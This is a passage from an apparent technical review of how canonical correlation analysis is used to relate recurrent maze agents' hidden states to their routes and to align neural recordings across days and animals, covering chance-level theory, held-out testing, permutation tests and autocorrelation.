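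CCA ignores how much the data vary along a direction. In a second analysis that addresses this, Li and colleagues computed the distances between the pictures of each pair of routes and between the corresponding average hidden states, then correlated the two sets of distances. Directions with large variance dominate such distances, so a faint trace of the route could not produce a high correlation. The correlation was 0.95 for a Mamba network in the maze, 0.85 for a Mamba network in Jumper, and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper. If these are distances between the original hidden states, as the text describes, the route accounts for much of the variation in the hidden state, at least in the maze. However, the plots label the distances with the letters that the article uses for the canonical weights, so they may instead be distances between canonical sums. Those would add little, because for normally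 distributed data a canonical correlation of $\rho$ already implies that squared distances along that mode correlate at $\rho^2$.

### PCA, cross-validation and held-out data

Jin and Liu describe their preprocessing in two ways in the 2025 article. In the results section, they write that they did not reduce the dimensionality of either dataset and only centred and standardised the columns. In the methods section, a diagram shows both datasets passing through PCA "to reduce dimensionality", but the section gives their sizes afterwards as 4,000 by 128 and 4,000 by 441, the full number of units and pixels. The two descriptions are consistent if PCA kept every component and so only rotated the data. If it discarded components, the correlations depend on how many it kept. Li and colleagues describe the number of components they kept only as an adjustable setting.

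Jin and Liu also repeated the whole analysis with other mazes, at other phases of training and under other replay conditions, and found high correlations each time. They call this "cross-validation", although the term normally means fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. The repetitions show that the result is not peculiar to one set of mazes, but Jin and Liu fitted new weights to the data each time, so any overfitting would have recurred too.

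Neither study reports a held-out correlation, which the researchers could compute by fitting the weights on routes from some mazes and applying them unchanged to routes from others. Splitting by maze matters because routes through the same maze share its obstacles. With 20,000 samples and a few dozen components, the held-out values would probably be only slightly lower. Overfitting is a greater risk in the 2025 analysis, particularly if it used all 569 columns, although correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 are well above the roughly 0.5 that unrelated data of that size would produce.

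### A control with the right actions and no memory

Any hidden state that makes the agent follow a route must encode the route's moves, because a linear layer reads each move from it. The correlations might reflect only this encoding. To test this, Li and colleagues constructed artificial hidden states. For each step of a real route, they drew a random vector and adjusted it until the output layer gave the same action as the trained agent. They then ran CCA on 10,000 artificial cycles and the pictures of the corresponding routes. The first three correlations were high, and the rest dropped sharply. With the same number of samples, a trained GRU's correlations stayed above 0.7 for ten modes.

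Li and colleagues suggest that the first three modes reflect basic position and action coding. Simple arithmetic gives a more exact explanation, assuming that they averaged the artificial states over each route as they did the real ones. Let $f_a$ be the share of steps on which the agent takes action $a$, and $m_a$ the average artificial state for that action. The average over a route is then

$$\bar h = \sum_{a} f_a\, m_a + \text{noise},$$

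and the noise shrinks as the route gets longer. There are four actions, and their shares add up to 1, so $\bar h$ contains three independent numbers. These are informative about the route, since an agent that mostly moves right and up ends up to the right of and above its start. They cannot support a fourth mode. The collapse after three modes is therefore what one would expect of hidden states that encode only actions, and the trained networks' further modes must come from something else.

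The 2025 article reports a similar control inconsistently. The text puts correlations for random networks near 0.1 to 0.2, but the figure caption describes strong correlations in the first few modes and a rapid drop from the fourth. The values in the text may be for later modes or for a different baseline, since the text also mentions models that kept only the output layer. They cannot be for the leading modes of the full matrices, where chance alone would give higher values. The figure agrees with the larger control by Li and colleagues and is more credible than the text.

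### Whether an untrained memory would do as well

Li and colleagues describe their control as an untrained recurrent network with random weights, but their algorithm draws new random numbers at every step instead of running such a network. Its only inputs are the list of actions, the output layer and the number of hidden units, so the artificial states contain nothing about what the agent saw, at that step or earlier. The control therefore rules out action coding as the explanation for ten modes, but not passive memory, in which a recurrent network retains traces of its inputs simply because its hidden state carries forward.

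Passive memory can be quite rich. *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) describes reservoir computing, which keeps a network's recurrent weights at their random initial values and trains only the output layer. The random part expands the input history into many nonlinear features, from which a linear layer can often compute the answer. In *From implicit learning to explicit representations* (2022), a network of this kind controls a robot that has to alternate right and left turns at a maze intersection. Since training changes only the output weights, any memory of the last turn has to come from the random connections. CCA also looks for linear combinations of hidden units, so it could find the same information in an untrained network. Studies of speech models have used untrained recurrent networks as a baseline for this reason, and *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) notes that researchers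 can sometimes decode substantial information from them.

The right control for the maze would be to feed the replayed observations to an untrained GRU, average its hidden states over each route, and run CCA on the same pictures. Neither study ran this control, so we can only infer the likely outcome.

The observations contain almost enough information to reconstruct the route. With obstacles in 30 per cent of cells, all eight cells around the agent are free only about 6 per cent of the time ($0.7^8 \approx 0.06$). Successive views share six of their nine cells, so the shift in obstacles usually shows which way the agent moved. The replay procedure also suits a network with a short memory. A 20-step route passes through the network 50 times during the warm-up, and the average then combines information from every step. Even a network without memory could produce more than three modes if its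 hidden state responded to the current view. The averages of the eight surrounding cells and the three independent action shares give up to eleven numbers, though these would not necessarily correlate with the pictures at 0.7.

On the other hand, working out a move from two successive views requires comparing them, and random connections may do this poorly. In other navigation agents, an untrained memory can fall far short of a trained one. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without vision to reach a given point in virtual houses, using only their own position and heading and the goal's coordinates. They then led an untrained network of the same design along the trained agents' paths and tried to decode a floor plan from each memory. The decoded plans overlapped with the true plan by 32.5 per cent for trained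 memories and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. They also gave the memories to a second agent at the start of the same journey. The trained memory raised its path efficiency by 13 percentage points, while the untrained memory helped no more than an empty one.

These results do not settle the question for the maze agents. The house agents used information from up to about a thousand steps back, far more steps than a route through a 10 by 10 grid takes. A floor plan is also harder to derive from the inputs than the agent's route, so an untrained network could fail to encode the floor plan and still encode the route.

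The possible baselines differ in what information they make available to CCA:

| Hidden states | Current action | Current view | Earlier views | Learned recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, constrained to give the right action | yes | no | no | no |
| Observations averaged over the route, no network | no | yes | no | no |
| Untrained network on replayed observations | no | yes | yes | no |
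| Trained network | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the first and last rows have results. If the untrained network also reached a correlation of 0.7 in ten modes, the trained network's correlations would not be evidence of learning. If the untrained network reached 0.7 in only five, the other five would probably be due to training.

One practical difficulty is that an untrained GRU may not settle into a cycle. Jin and Liu measured the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a small difference between two hidden states grows or shrinks. For small disturbances, it was typically about −0.004 in the trained network, where differences slowly die out, and +0.028 in a random one, where they grow. They could reduce the random network's recurrent weights until differences die out there too. They could also plot the correlations throughout training, starting with the first generation. They report high correlations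 at various phases of training but don't say how early. High correlations before the agent could navigate would point to passive memory.

### What the action filter selects

A separate problem is that the action-consistency filter comes close to circular analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this as selecting data by a criterion related to the result being tested. The filter keeps only hidden states from which the output layer recovers every move, and the moves and starting point completely determine the route. Some correlation between the remaining states and the picture of the route is therefore guaranteed.

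In the random control, artificial states that meet the same requirement produce three high correlations, so the requirement alone does not explain all ten. But the filter also limits the analysis to routes that the network can reproduce under replay. The correlations therefore describe the hidden states behind successful, repeated behaviour and may not hold while the agent is still searching or lost. Running the same CCA on hidden states from ordinary play, including failed attempts, would test this.

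The cycles that the filter rejects would be an especially useful comparison because they come from the same trained network and observations as the accepted cycles but produce wrong actions. If CCA found ten high correlations between the rejected cycles and the routes that supplied the observations, the hidden state would reflect the route because the observations do, whether or not it could make the agent follow that route. If the correlations were much lower, the match would be specific to hidden states that generate the behaviour. Li and colleagues already produced many rejected cycles, so the comparison would need no new training.

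### A stored route or a map

Jin and Liu interpret the correlations as evidence that the agent has internalised spatial concepts such as direction and distance, and they call the result a world model in their article's title. The route pictures cannot support so broad a claim, because a network could correlate strongly with them by storing only a list of moves, such as two steps right and three up. The position after any number of steps is the sum of the moves so far, so the network would need no record of which other cells are free. Both studies also injected altered hidden states into running agents, but an agent that speeds up after such an injection may be following either a stored route or a map.

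The experiments by Wijmans and colleagues come closer to separating the two. The second agent received the first one's memory and used it in ways that a list of moves would not allow. It cut out detours, took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited, and did equally well when it had to travel from the goal back to the start.

The maze agents would allow a similar test. After an agent has learned a route, the experimenter could block one cell on it, or swap the start and the goal, while leaving the hidden state intact. An agent with a map should find a good alternative sooner than one whose hidden state has been cleared. If the agent has stored only a route, the old hidden state should help little and might make the agent keep trying to enter the blocked cell.

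## Unrelated data: how large correlations get by chance

If we fill two matrices with independent random numbers, every true canonical correlation between them is 0. In their review, Bykhovskaya and Gorin ran CCA on such data, with 100 variables in one set, 150 in the other and 500 samples. The squared correlations ranged from near 0 to about 0.75, so the largest correlation was about 0.86. This happens because CCA has 250 weights to adjust and can fit them to noise. The high correlations in the maze studies are therefore evidence only to the extent that they exceed the correlations CCA finds in unrelated data of the same size.

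### Correlations of exactly 1

Once we subtract its mean, a column of $n$ measurements sums to 0, so it is a vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The weighted sums of $p$ hidden units fill a $p$-dimensional subspace of that space, and the weighted sums of $q$ task variables fill a $q$-dimensional one. A canonical correlation of 1 means the two subspaces share a direction.

With four samples, two units and two task variables, the space has three dimensions and each subspace is a plane through the origin. Two planes through the origin always share at least a line. Any vector on that line is both a weighted sum of the units and a weighted sum of the task variables, so the largest canonical correlation is 1 regardless of the data.

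The subspaces share at least $p + q - (n-1)$ dimensions whenever this number is positive. With 128 units, 441 pixels and 500 samples, that gives $569 - 499 = 70$ modes with a correlation of exactly 1. Neither set is large enough to fit the other perfectly on its own, but together they have more columns than the space has dimensions. With 570 or more samples, no correlation has to be 1, but the largest chance correlation is still about 0.998 at 600 samples and 0.89 at 1,000.

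### The Wachter law

These last two figures come from a result that Kenneth Wachter published in 1980. Let $c_1 = p/n$ and $c_2 = q/n$, with $c_1 + c_2 < 1$. If the two sets are unrelated and the samples are independent, then for large $p$, $q$ and $n$ nearly all the squared canonical correlations lie between a lower edge $\lambda_-$ and an upper edge $\lambda_+$, whose square roots are

$$\sqrt{\lambda_+} = \sqrt{c_2(1-c_1)} + \sqrt{c_1(1-c_2)}, \qquad \sqrt{\lambda_-} = \left|\sqrt{c_2(1-c_1)} - \sqrt{c_1(1-c_2)}\right|.$$

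Between these edges, a squared correlation $x$ has the density

$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - x)(x - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\, c\, x(1-x)},$$

where $c$ is the smaller of $c_1$ and $c_2$. The largest chance correlation is close to $\sqrt{\lambda_+}$. Strictly, $n$ should be $n-1$ when the means come from the data, as Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, points out, but at the sizes of the maze studies this changes almost nothing.

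If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the angles with $\sin^2\varphi_1 = c_1$ and $\sin^2\varphi_2 = c_2$, the formula becomes $\sqrt{\lambda_+} = \sin(\varphi_1 + \varphi_2)$. The largest chance correlation reaches 1 when the angles add up to 90 degrees, which happens exactly when $c_1 + c_2 = 1$. When $n$ is much larger than $p$ and $q$, $\sqrt{\lambda_+}$ is roughly $(\sqrt p + \sqrt q)/\sqrt n$, so halving the chance level requires four times as many samples. With only one task variable, $\lambda_+$ is close to $p/n$, the share of variance that a regression on $p$ irrelevant units explains.

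The distribution of these chance correlations depends only on $p$, $q$ and $n$. Correlations among the units, or among neighbouring pixels in a route picture, don't affect it, because CCA is invariant to linear transformations within each set. Columns that are constant or exact combinations of other columns do not count towards $p$ or $q$.

Wachter's setting assumes normally distributed data, but hidden-unit activations are seldom normal. Ma and Yang (2022) proved in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations* that the same upper edge holds for linear mixtures of independent variables, provided extreme values are rare enough for the fourth moments to be finite. Hidden units may not be such mixtures either, so the formula is an approximation for them. Rice checked the theory on real stock returns. He shifted one group of industries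 in time against another, which breaks any same-day link, and computed $-\tfrac12\sum_k \ln(1-r_k^2)$ from the sample canonical correlations $r_k$. The theory predicted an average of 0.0660 for unrelated data, and the shifted returns gave 0.0653.

### Chance levels for the maze studies

The table applies the law to 441 pixels and several sample sizes. The 2025 maze agent has 128 units, and the rows with 256 units assume that the 2026 study used a network of that size. The typical value is the root mean square correlation over all modes, which for unrelated data is $\sqrt{q/(n-1)}$, where $q$ is the number of variables in the larger set.

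| Samples | Units | Smallest | Typical | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 256 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 20,000 | 256 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

For the second row, $c_1 = 0.032$ and $c_2 = 0.110$. The two terms on the right-hand side of the formula are 0.327 and 0.169, which add up to 0.50 and differ by 0.16. All 128 chance correlations lie roughly between 0.16 and 0.50.

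The largest correlation varies little from one random dataset to the next. It follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalue of many kinds of random matrix. At this size, that distribution gives a mean of about 0.491 and a standard deviation of 0.004. If the samples are independent, correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 from 4,000 samples are therefore far above what this number of units and pixels would produce by chance, and so are ten modes above 0.7 from 10,000 or more.

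This conclusion depends heavily on the samples being independent. With 256 units, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 at about 2,400 independent samples. With 128 units, it would produce 0.7 at about 1,850 samples and 0.8 at about 1,330. If the 4,000 routes of the 2025 study carried only as much information as 1,330 independent ones, correlations at the lower end of its reported range could arise by chance.

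These figures also assume no prior PCA. PCA reduces each set separately, without using the pairing between them, so for unrelated data the numbers of components retained simply replace $p$ and $q$. With 30 components on each side and 4,000 samples, the largest chance correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.17. Li and colleagues used PCA, so the chance level in their study was probably well below 0.36.

Ridge regularisation also changes the chance distribution, and the Wachter formula does not cover this change. In *Adaptable Regularized CCA Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Random Vectors*, Haoran Li (2026; not the Li of the maze study) develops tests of independence for CCA with both PCA and ridge, including a way to choose the ridge penalty from the data.

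In the maze studies, the gradual decline in correlation across modes is weaker evidence than the size of the correlations. For unrelated data with 4,000 samples, the first ten chance correlations would also decline gradually, from about 0.49 to 0.45.

### Weak correlations and tilted directions

When the two sets really are related, noise can hide a weak correlation entirely. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors*, studied data with a few true correlations and otherwise unrelated noise. They found a sharp threshold for the true correlation $\rho$:

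$$\rho_c^2 = \sqrt{\frac{c_1 c_2}{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}}.$$

If $\rho^2$ is at or below this value, the corresponding sample correlation converges to the upper edge of the noise and does not stand out. Above the threshold, it separates from the noise, and its square converges to

$$\rho^2\left(1 - c_1 + \frac{c_1}{\rho^2}\right)\left(1 - c_2 + \frac{c_2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

which is always larger than $\rho^2$ unless $\rho = 1$. For 4,000 samples, 128 units and 441 pixels, $\rho_c^2$ is 0.064, so the threshold for the correlation itself is about 0.25.

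Bao and colleagues illustrated this by simulating sets of 500 and 1,000 variables with 5,000 samples, repeated 1,000 times. The true correlations were 0.71, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.40. The formula gives sample correlations of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.74 for the first three. The fourth was just below the threshold, and its sample correlation was 0.71, at the upper edge of the noise. A researcher who saw only the four sample values could not tell that the true correlations differed so much.

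A correlation above the threshold still leaves the directions uncertain. In Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, the measure of error is the angle between the estimated weighted sum and the true one, each taken as a vector of $n$ sample values. They chose this angle because an angle between the weights themselves would change with the units of measurement. They proved that it does not shrink to zero when $p$, $q$ and $n$ grow in proportion. For the $p$-variable set, its squared sine converges to

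$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)(\tau_p - 1)}{(\tau_p-1)(\tau_q-1)\rho^2 - 1}\cdot\frac{(\tau_q-1)\rho^2+1}{(\tau_p-1)\rho^2+1}, \qquad \tau_p = \frac{n}{p},\quad \tau_q = \frac{n}{q},$$

and exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives the formula for the other set.

The main example has sets of 1,000 and 1,500 variables, 8,000 samples and one true correlation of 0.7. CCA estimates this correlation at about 0.81, and the estimated weighted sums lie about 25 and 28 degrees from the true ones. A single simulation with uniformly distributed noise gave 25.4 and 29.6 degrees. Noise with very heavy tails gave similar angles, although the proof does not cover it.

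The same formulas give the following values for 4,000 samples, 128 units and 441 pixels:

| True correlation | In-sample correlation | Angle, hidden units | Angle, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.495 | near 90° | near 90° |
| 0.3 | 0.502 | 51° | 60° |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 21° | 32° |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 8° | 14° |

Bykhovskaya and Gorin expect the angles in the top row to be close to 90 degrees but have not proved it. A true correlation of 0.3 is above the threshold, yet in a single dataset it would be hard to distinguish from noise, and the estimated direction would be mostly wrong. The estimate is less accurate on the picture side than on the hidden side because the picture side has more columns to fit.

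One can also invert the calculation, as they recommend, to estimate the true correlation from a sample value that is clearly above the noise. A sample correlation of 0.8 from 4,000 independent samples corresponds to a true value of about 0.76, and one of 0.7 from 10,000 samples with 256 units corresponds to about 0.67. The correlations of strong modes in datasets of this size are therefore only slightly inflated. The theory assumes that only a few true correlations stand out from unrelated noise, which may not hold for a trained network, so it is still worth checking the correlation directly on fresh data.

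### Held-out correlation

To measure a held-out correlation, the researcher divides the samples into a training part and a test part and proceeds as follows:

1. Using the training part only, compute the mean and scale of each column, fit PCA to each set, and choose the number of components and any ridge penalty.
2. Fit CCA to the processed training data to obtain the weights $a_k$ and $b_k$.
3. Apply the training means, scales, principal components and weights to the test part without changing any of them.
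4. Correlate the two resulting sums, one mode at a time.

If the sets are unrelated, the test correlation is around 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}$ for independent samples. Suppose we split 4,000 unrelated samples into 3,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, again with 128 units and 441 pixels. The first in-sample correlation would be about 0.57, because there are fewer samples to fit, and the test correlation would be within about 0.06 of 0 in most splits.

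For related data, the true first correlation normally lies between the in-sample and held-out values. The in-sample value tends to be too high because CCA chose the weights to maximise it. The held-out value tends to be too low because the estimated directions differ from the true first pair, which has the highest correlation in the population. A large gap between the two values is a sign that the sample is too small for the number of columns.

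Fitting PCA to all the samples before the split is a common shortcut. It cannot make unrelated sets correlate on the test part, because PCA ignores how samples are paired across the two sets. But the test samples then help to choose the directions, so the result no longer measures how the procedure performs on unseen data. Choosing the number of components that gives the highest test correlation is a more serious error, because that choice uses the pairing. Researchers should choose the number using only the training part, for example by splitting it again.

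Cross-validation repeats the procedure so that each part of the data serves as the test part once. The test correlations should keep their signs, because taking absolute values would turn noise around 0 into a positive average. When two modes have nearly equal correlations, the fit can mix them differently in each split, so the fourth mode of one split may resemble the fifth of another. Comparing the space that several modes span is then safer than matching them one by one.

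A high held-out correlation rules out overfitting but not confounding. If the activations and the number of bricks destroyed both change with elapsed time, they will be correlated in the test episodes too.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the chance level from the data. The researcher shuffles the rows of $Y$, so that each hidden state is paired with the task variables of another random sample, and runs CCA again. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a null distribution for the largest correlation. The p-value is the share of runs, including the original, whose largest correlation is at least as high as the original's. With 2,000 runs in total, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/2,000.

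Each shuffle requires a new fit. If the researcher kept the original weights, the shuffled correlations would scatter around 0, and an in-sample correlation of 0.49 from pure noise would look highly significant. Shuffling doesn't change the covariances within each set, so the researcher can skip repeating the PCA and recompute only $\Sigma_{xy}$ before each new fit.

The permutation test's main advantage over the classical formulas for significance is that it does not assume normal data. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis*, describe those formulas as sensitive to departures from normality, especially outliers. However, a p-value does not measure the strength of a relation. Even a true correlation of 0.1 is significant in a large enough sample, so a held-out correlation is still needed alongside the permutation test.

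### Testing modes after the first

Many researchers test every mode with the same set of shuffles, for example by comparing the second correlation with the second correlations from the shuffled data. Winkler and colleagues show that this is valid only for the first mode. Shuffling simulates data with no relation at all, but a test of the second mode should determine whether any relation remains beyond the first mode.

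Suppose that, in a dataset with the same sizes as the 2025 maze study, nine modes are real and strong and everything else is noise. Bao and colleagues proved that the tenth sample correlation then behaves like the largest correlation of pure noise, which is about 0.49 at these sizes. In shuffled data, the tenth correlation is only the tenth largest of pure noise, about 0.45. Nearly every shuffle would therefore fall below the observed value, and the test would wrongly declare the tenth mode real.

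Winkler and colleagues propose a stepwise test instead. To test mode $k$, they remove the first $k-1$ canonical sums from both sets, shuffle what remains, and run CCA on it. They then compare the observed correlation $r_k$ with the largest correlation in the shuffled remainder. Alternatively, they compare a statistic that pools all the remaining modes, $-\sum_{i \ge k}\ln(1 - r_i^2)$, with its value in the shuffled remainder. The final p-value for mode $k$ is the largest p-value among modes 1 to $k$, and testing stops at the first mode that is not significant. This prevents a weaker mode from counting as significant when a stronger one does not.

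The remainder has to include the directions of the larger set that have no partner in the smaller one. With 16 variables on one side and 20 on the other, CCA produces 16 modes, leaving four unpaired directions in the larger set. If the researcher drops them, the shuffled fits use only 16 variables on that side while the original fit used 20, so the comparison unfairly favors the original fit.

Winkler and colleagues measured how often significance tests give false positives, using 2,000 datasets of unrelated normal variables. Each dataset had 100 samples, with 16 variables in one set and 20 in the other. By the Wachter law, the largest chance correlation at that size is around 0.77. At a 5 per cent significance level, the usual method of computing a separate p-value for each mode gave at least one false positive in 18.3 per cent of the datasets, compared with 4.7 per cent for the stepwise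 test. When the researchers left out the directions in the larger set that have no partner in the smaller one, the stepwise test gave at least one false positive in 91 per cent.

Taking the largest p-value so far also brought the usual method down to 4.7 per cent in this simulation, but only because no mode was real and a non-significant first mode kept the later ones from being declared significant. When the first mode is real, its test no longer prevents false positives in the later modes.

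Another difficulty is that shuffling underestimates chance correlations in partial CCA. After the researcher regresses $R$ unwanted variables out of both sets, the residuals occupy only $n - R$ dimensions, and shuffling their rows moves them out of that smaller space. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 Breakout frames and removes the effect of time with 200 indicator columns, one for each time step. An irrelevant variable would correlate with 128 hidden units at about $\sqrt{128/800} = 0.40$, but the shuffled residuals would give about $\sqrt{128/999} = 0.36$. To correct this, Winkler and colleagues first express the residuals in $n - R$ new coordinates and shuffle those.

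All these tests assess the correlations but do not identify which units are responsible for them. Zhang and colleagues extended the stepwise method to loadings in 2022, according to *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023).

Shuffling also assumes that, if the sets are unrelated, every pairing of their rows is equally likely. Groups of related samples violate this assumption. For brain-imaging studies that include siblings, for example, Winkler and colleagues allow only shuffles that respect the family structure. Routes through the same maze are also related. If every maze contributed the same number of routes, the researcher could keep each maze's pictures together and swap them as a block with another maze's.

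## Recordings over time: when samples are not independent

In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule pointed out a strong correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Neither had caused the other, but both had changed gradually over several decades, and series that change gradually tend to correlate even if they are unrelated. Yule called these nonsense correlations. In 2021, Guido Meijer made the same point satirically by reporting that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency, according to The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*.

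Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons over 200 trials. Their firing rates and an unrelated behavioural variable all drifted slowly and at random. A multiple regression still predicted the variable almost perfectly from the neurons, and the standard significance test gave a false positive in all 1,000 repetitions.

Trained agents are prone to the same problem. A recurrent hidden state usually changes gradually, and so do many task variables, such as the number of bricks destroyed. The chance levels in the previous section assume independent samples, so they are too low for consecutive time steps.

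### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

A series is autocorrelated if its values correlate with earlier ones. The simplest model is the first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus fresh noise. Values $k$ steps apart then correlate at $\varphi^k$. With $\varphi = 0.95$, the correlation falls to about one half after 13 or 14 steps.

Suppose a hidden unit $x_t$ and a task variable $y_t$ are unrelated series of this kind, with mean 0, variance 1 and coefficients $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. Their sample correlation is roughly the average of the products $x_t y_t$. Products $k$ steps apart correlate at $(\varphi_1\varphi_2)^k$, so the variance of the average over $n$ steps is about

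$$\frac1n\left(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1}(\varphi_1\varphi_2)^k\right) = \frac1n\cdot\frac{1+\varphi_1\varphi_2}{1-\varphi_1\varphi_2}.$$

For independent samples, the variance would be $1/n$. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\varphi_1\varphi_2}{1+\varphi_1\varphi_2}.$$

With 10,000 steps and both coefficients at 0.95, the effective sample size is about 512. The values in the table come from the Wachter formula, using effective sample sizes, 128 hidden units and 10 task variables.

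| Coefficient of both series | Effective sample size | Largest chance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1,050 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 512 | 0.62 |

The effective sample size depends on the coefficients only through their product. If the environment draws a task variable afresh at every step, $\varphi_2$ is 0 and the effective sample size is the full 10,000, however slowly the hidden state changes.

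A permutation test that shuffles single time steps does not account for autocorrelation. Shuffling one set of measurements destroys its autocorrelation, so the null distribution centres on about 0.14. If unrelated slow signals produce a correlation near 0.6, nearly every such test will give a false positive.

The value of 0.62 is approximate because the effective sample size comes from the correlation between two single series, whereas CCA fits 138 weights at once. It is probably somewhat too high, since the slowest components of the signals cause most of the chance correlation, and the weights on the first few dozen units may already exploit most of those components. The approximation gets worse as the coefficients approach 1. At 0.99, the effective sample size is only about 100, and with 138 columns, 100 independent samples would force a correlation of exactly 1. The actual data have 10,000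 rows, so the correlation can be lower.

A simulation would give a better figure. The researcher generates 128 series and 10 unrelated series with the same coefficients and length as the real ones, runs the same PCA and CCA, and records the largest correlation. Repeating this a few hundred times shows the range of largest correlations to expect from unrelated data. Real units differ in how quickly they change, and a slow signal may be weakly present in many of them, so it is safer to fit one autoregressive model to all the units together than to each one separately.

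Autoregressive models describe filtered random noise, and a hidden state that jumps when the agent passes a door doesn't resemble filtered noise. Harris tried to remove the autocorrelation by fitting an autoregressive model to each series and analysing the residuals. His simulated neurons changed in steps, so slow trends remained and the standard test still gave too many false positives. A first-order autoregressive series with coefficient $\varphi = 1$ is a random walk. It has no useful effective sample size, because the spread of chance correlations between two random walks does not shrink as the recording gets longer.

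### Aligning neural activity across days and animals

Neuroscientists also use CCA to compare two sets of neural activity. Electrodes implanted in a monkey's brain pick up different neurons over months, so researchers cannot compare the recordings neuron by neuron. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) asked whether the activity of the whole population still followed the same course when a monkey repeated a familiar movement. Six monkeys moved a handle from a central point to one of several targets, usually eight, and the recordings from each monkey spanned about 20 to 750 days.

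For each day, the researchers counted nerve impulses in 30-millisecond bins, smoothed the counts, and used PCA to reduce roughly a hundred channels to a few components, ten for the primary motor cortex. They then matched rows from two days by target and time within the reach, and ran CCA. Because the paired samples came from different days, a high canonical correlation means that some combination of neurons on each day depended in the same way on the target and the time since the movement began.

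In one monkey, the first four canonical correlations between days averaged 93 per cent of the values for two sets of trials from the same day. Without alignment, the figure was 38 per cent. CCA maximises the correlations, so part of that gain is automatic, and the comparison with same-day trials is more informative. Gallego and colleagues also trained a decoder on one day's activity to predict hand velocity, then applied it to aligned activity from later days. It did almost as well as a decoder trained on the later day, even after two years.

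*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (Safaie, Chang and colleagues, 2023) used the method to compare different animals, with 126 pairs of sessions from three monkeys reaching to eight targets and 13 pairs from four mice pulling a joystick. Correlations between monkeys were close to those within one monkey. They were lower between mice, whose movements also varied more from trial to trial. In a further task, monkeys reached for randomly placed targets, and the activity still aligned well when the researchers matched up to 29 kinds of movement by starting point, direction and duration.

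Autocorrelated noise cannot explain these results, though establishing what the recordings share is harder. Each monkey session contributed 15 reaches to each of eight targets, with 15 bins per reach, for a total of 1,800 samples. If the original counts were independent, smoothing alone would make neighbouring bins correlate at about 0.91 and reduce the effective sample size to roughly 470. With ten components on each side, this reduction raises the largest chance correlation from about 0.15 to 0.29, still well below the correlation expected within the same animal on the same day.

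### Population structure from simpler features

Neurons in the motor cortex respond to the direction of a reach, their activity changes smoothly over time, and the activity of many neurons rises and falls together. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham argued in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017) that these simple features can produce apparent structure in a whole population. A researcher who claims a new population-level finding should show that it is stronger than these features alone would produce.

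Their test generates artificial recordings that have the simple features and are otherwise as random as possible. The data form a three-way array $Z_{tkc}$ of the activity of neuron $k$ at time $t$ in condition $c$, here the target of the reach. After removal of the average levels for each time, neuron and condition, the covariance between two times $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Sigma^{T}_{ij} = \sum_{k}\sum_{c} Z_{ikc}\,Z_{jkc},$$

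and the covariances between neurons and between conditions have the same form. The tensor maximum entropy method draws surrogate arrays from the most random distribution that matches these averages and covariances in expectation. The researcher repeats the analysis on many surrogates and checks whether the real result exceeds theirs.

Surrogates can also match only some of the covariances. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* (2021) used three kinds, adding the covariances over time, neural dimensions and stimuli one after another. A result that exceeds the first kind but not the last would show which simple feature was responsible.

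Gallego and colleagues used surrogate data that matched the real recordings' covariances across neurons and reach directions, but not across time. Canonical correlations with the surrogates were lower than those between real recordings, so shared directional tuning did not fully explain the real correlations. Smoothness over time could still have contributed, because the surrogates lacked it. Safaie and colleagues list covariance across time among the features their surrogates preserve, and also found lower correlations than in the real data.

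Neither kind of surrogate reproduces the particular time course that a neuron follows on every reach, whatever the target. If activity in both animals rises at the start of a movement and falls at the end, CCA can align that shared time course. Subtracting the average over all targets at each moment would leave only the differences between targets. One would do the same for Breakout frames matched by time step.

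A result can fail to exceed the surrogates just because there is too little data. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) used the same test on a different population structure, in which activity appears to rotate. The result was significant for the full population but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the smaller number of muscle and movement signals.

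Gallego and colleagues also tested other explanations. They simulated neurons that responded only to the direction and speed of the hand, and these aligned, but less well than real neurons. Alignment based on each neuron's average activity during a reach also gave lower correlations. To test whether CCA "might be too powerful" and could make unstable activity look stable, they multiplied the activity in each trial by a cosine wave, which changed its time course but kept the clusters for different targets. The correlations fell, so CCA does not give high correlations for all activity.

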